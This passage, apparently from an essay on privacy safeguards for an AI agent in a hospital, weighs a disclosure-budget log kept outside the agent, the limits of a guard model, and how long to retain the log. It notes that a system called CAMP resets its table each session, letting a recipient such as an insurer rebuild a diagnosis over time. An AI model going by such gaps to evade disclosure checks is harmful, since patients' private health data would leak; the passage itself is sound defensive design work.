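The hospital can reduce this risk by recording less. A disclosure budget requires only the recipient, the patient, the fields disclosed and how much of the budget each one uses, so the log can show that the insurer received the drug name without including "sertraline". A program outside the agent can keep this log and return only a yes or no, so the agent can't repeat what the log contains. But this log wouldn't help a guard model that has to read the actual answers to judge what they imply together.

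Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. CAMP discards its table after each session, which leaves little to steal but lets a recipient start again with a clean record. A hospital that wants to stop an insurer from piecing together a diagnosis over several years has to keep the log for that long.
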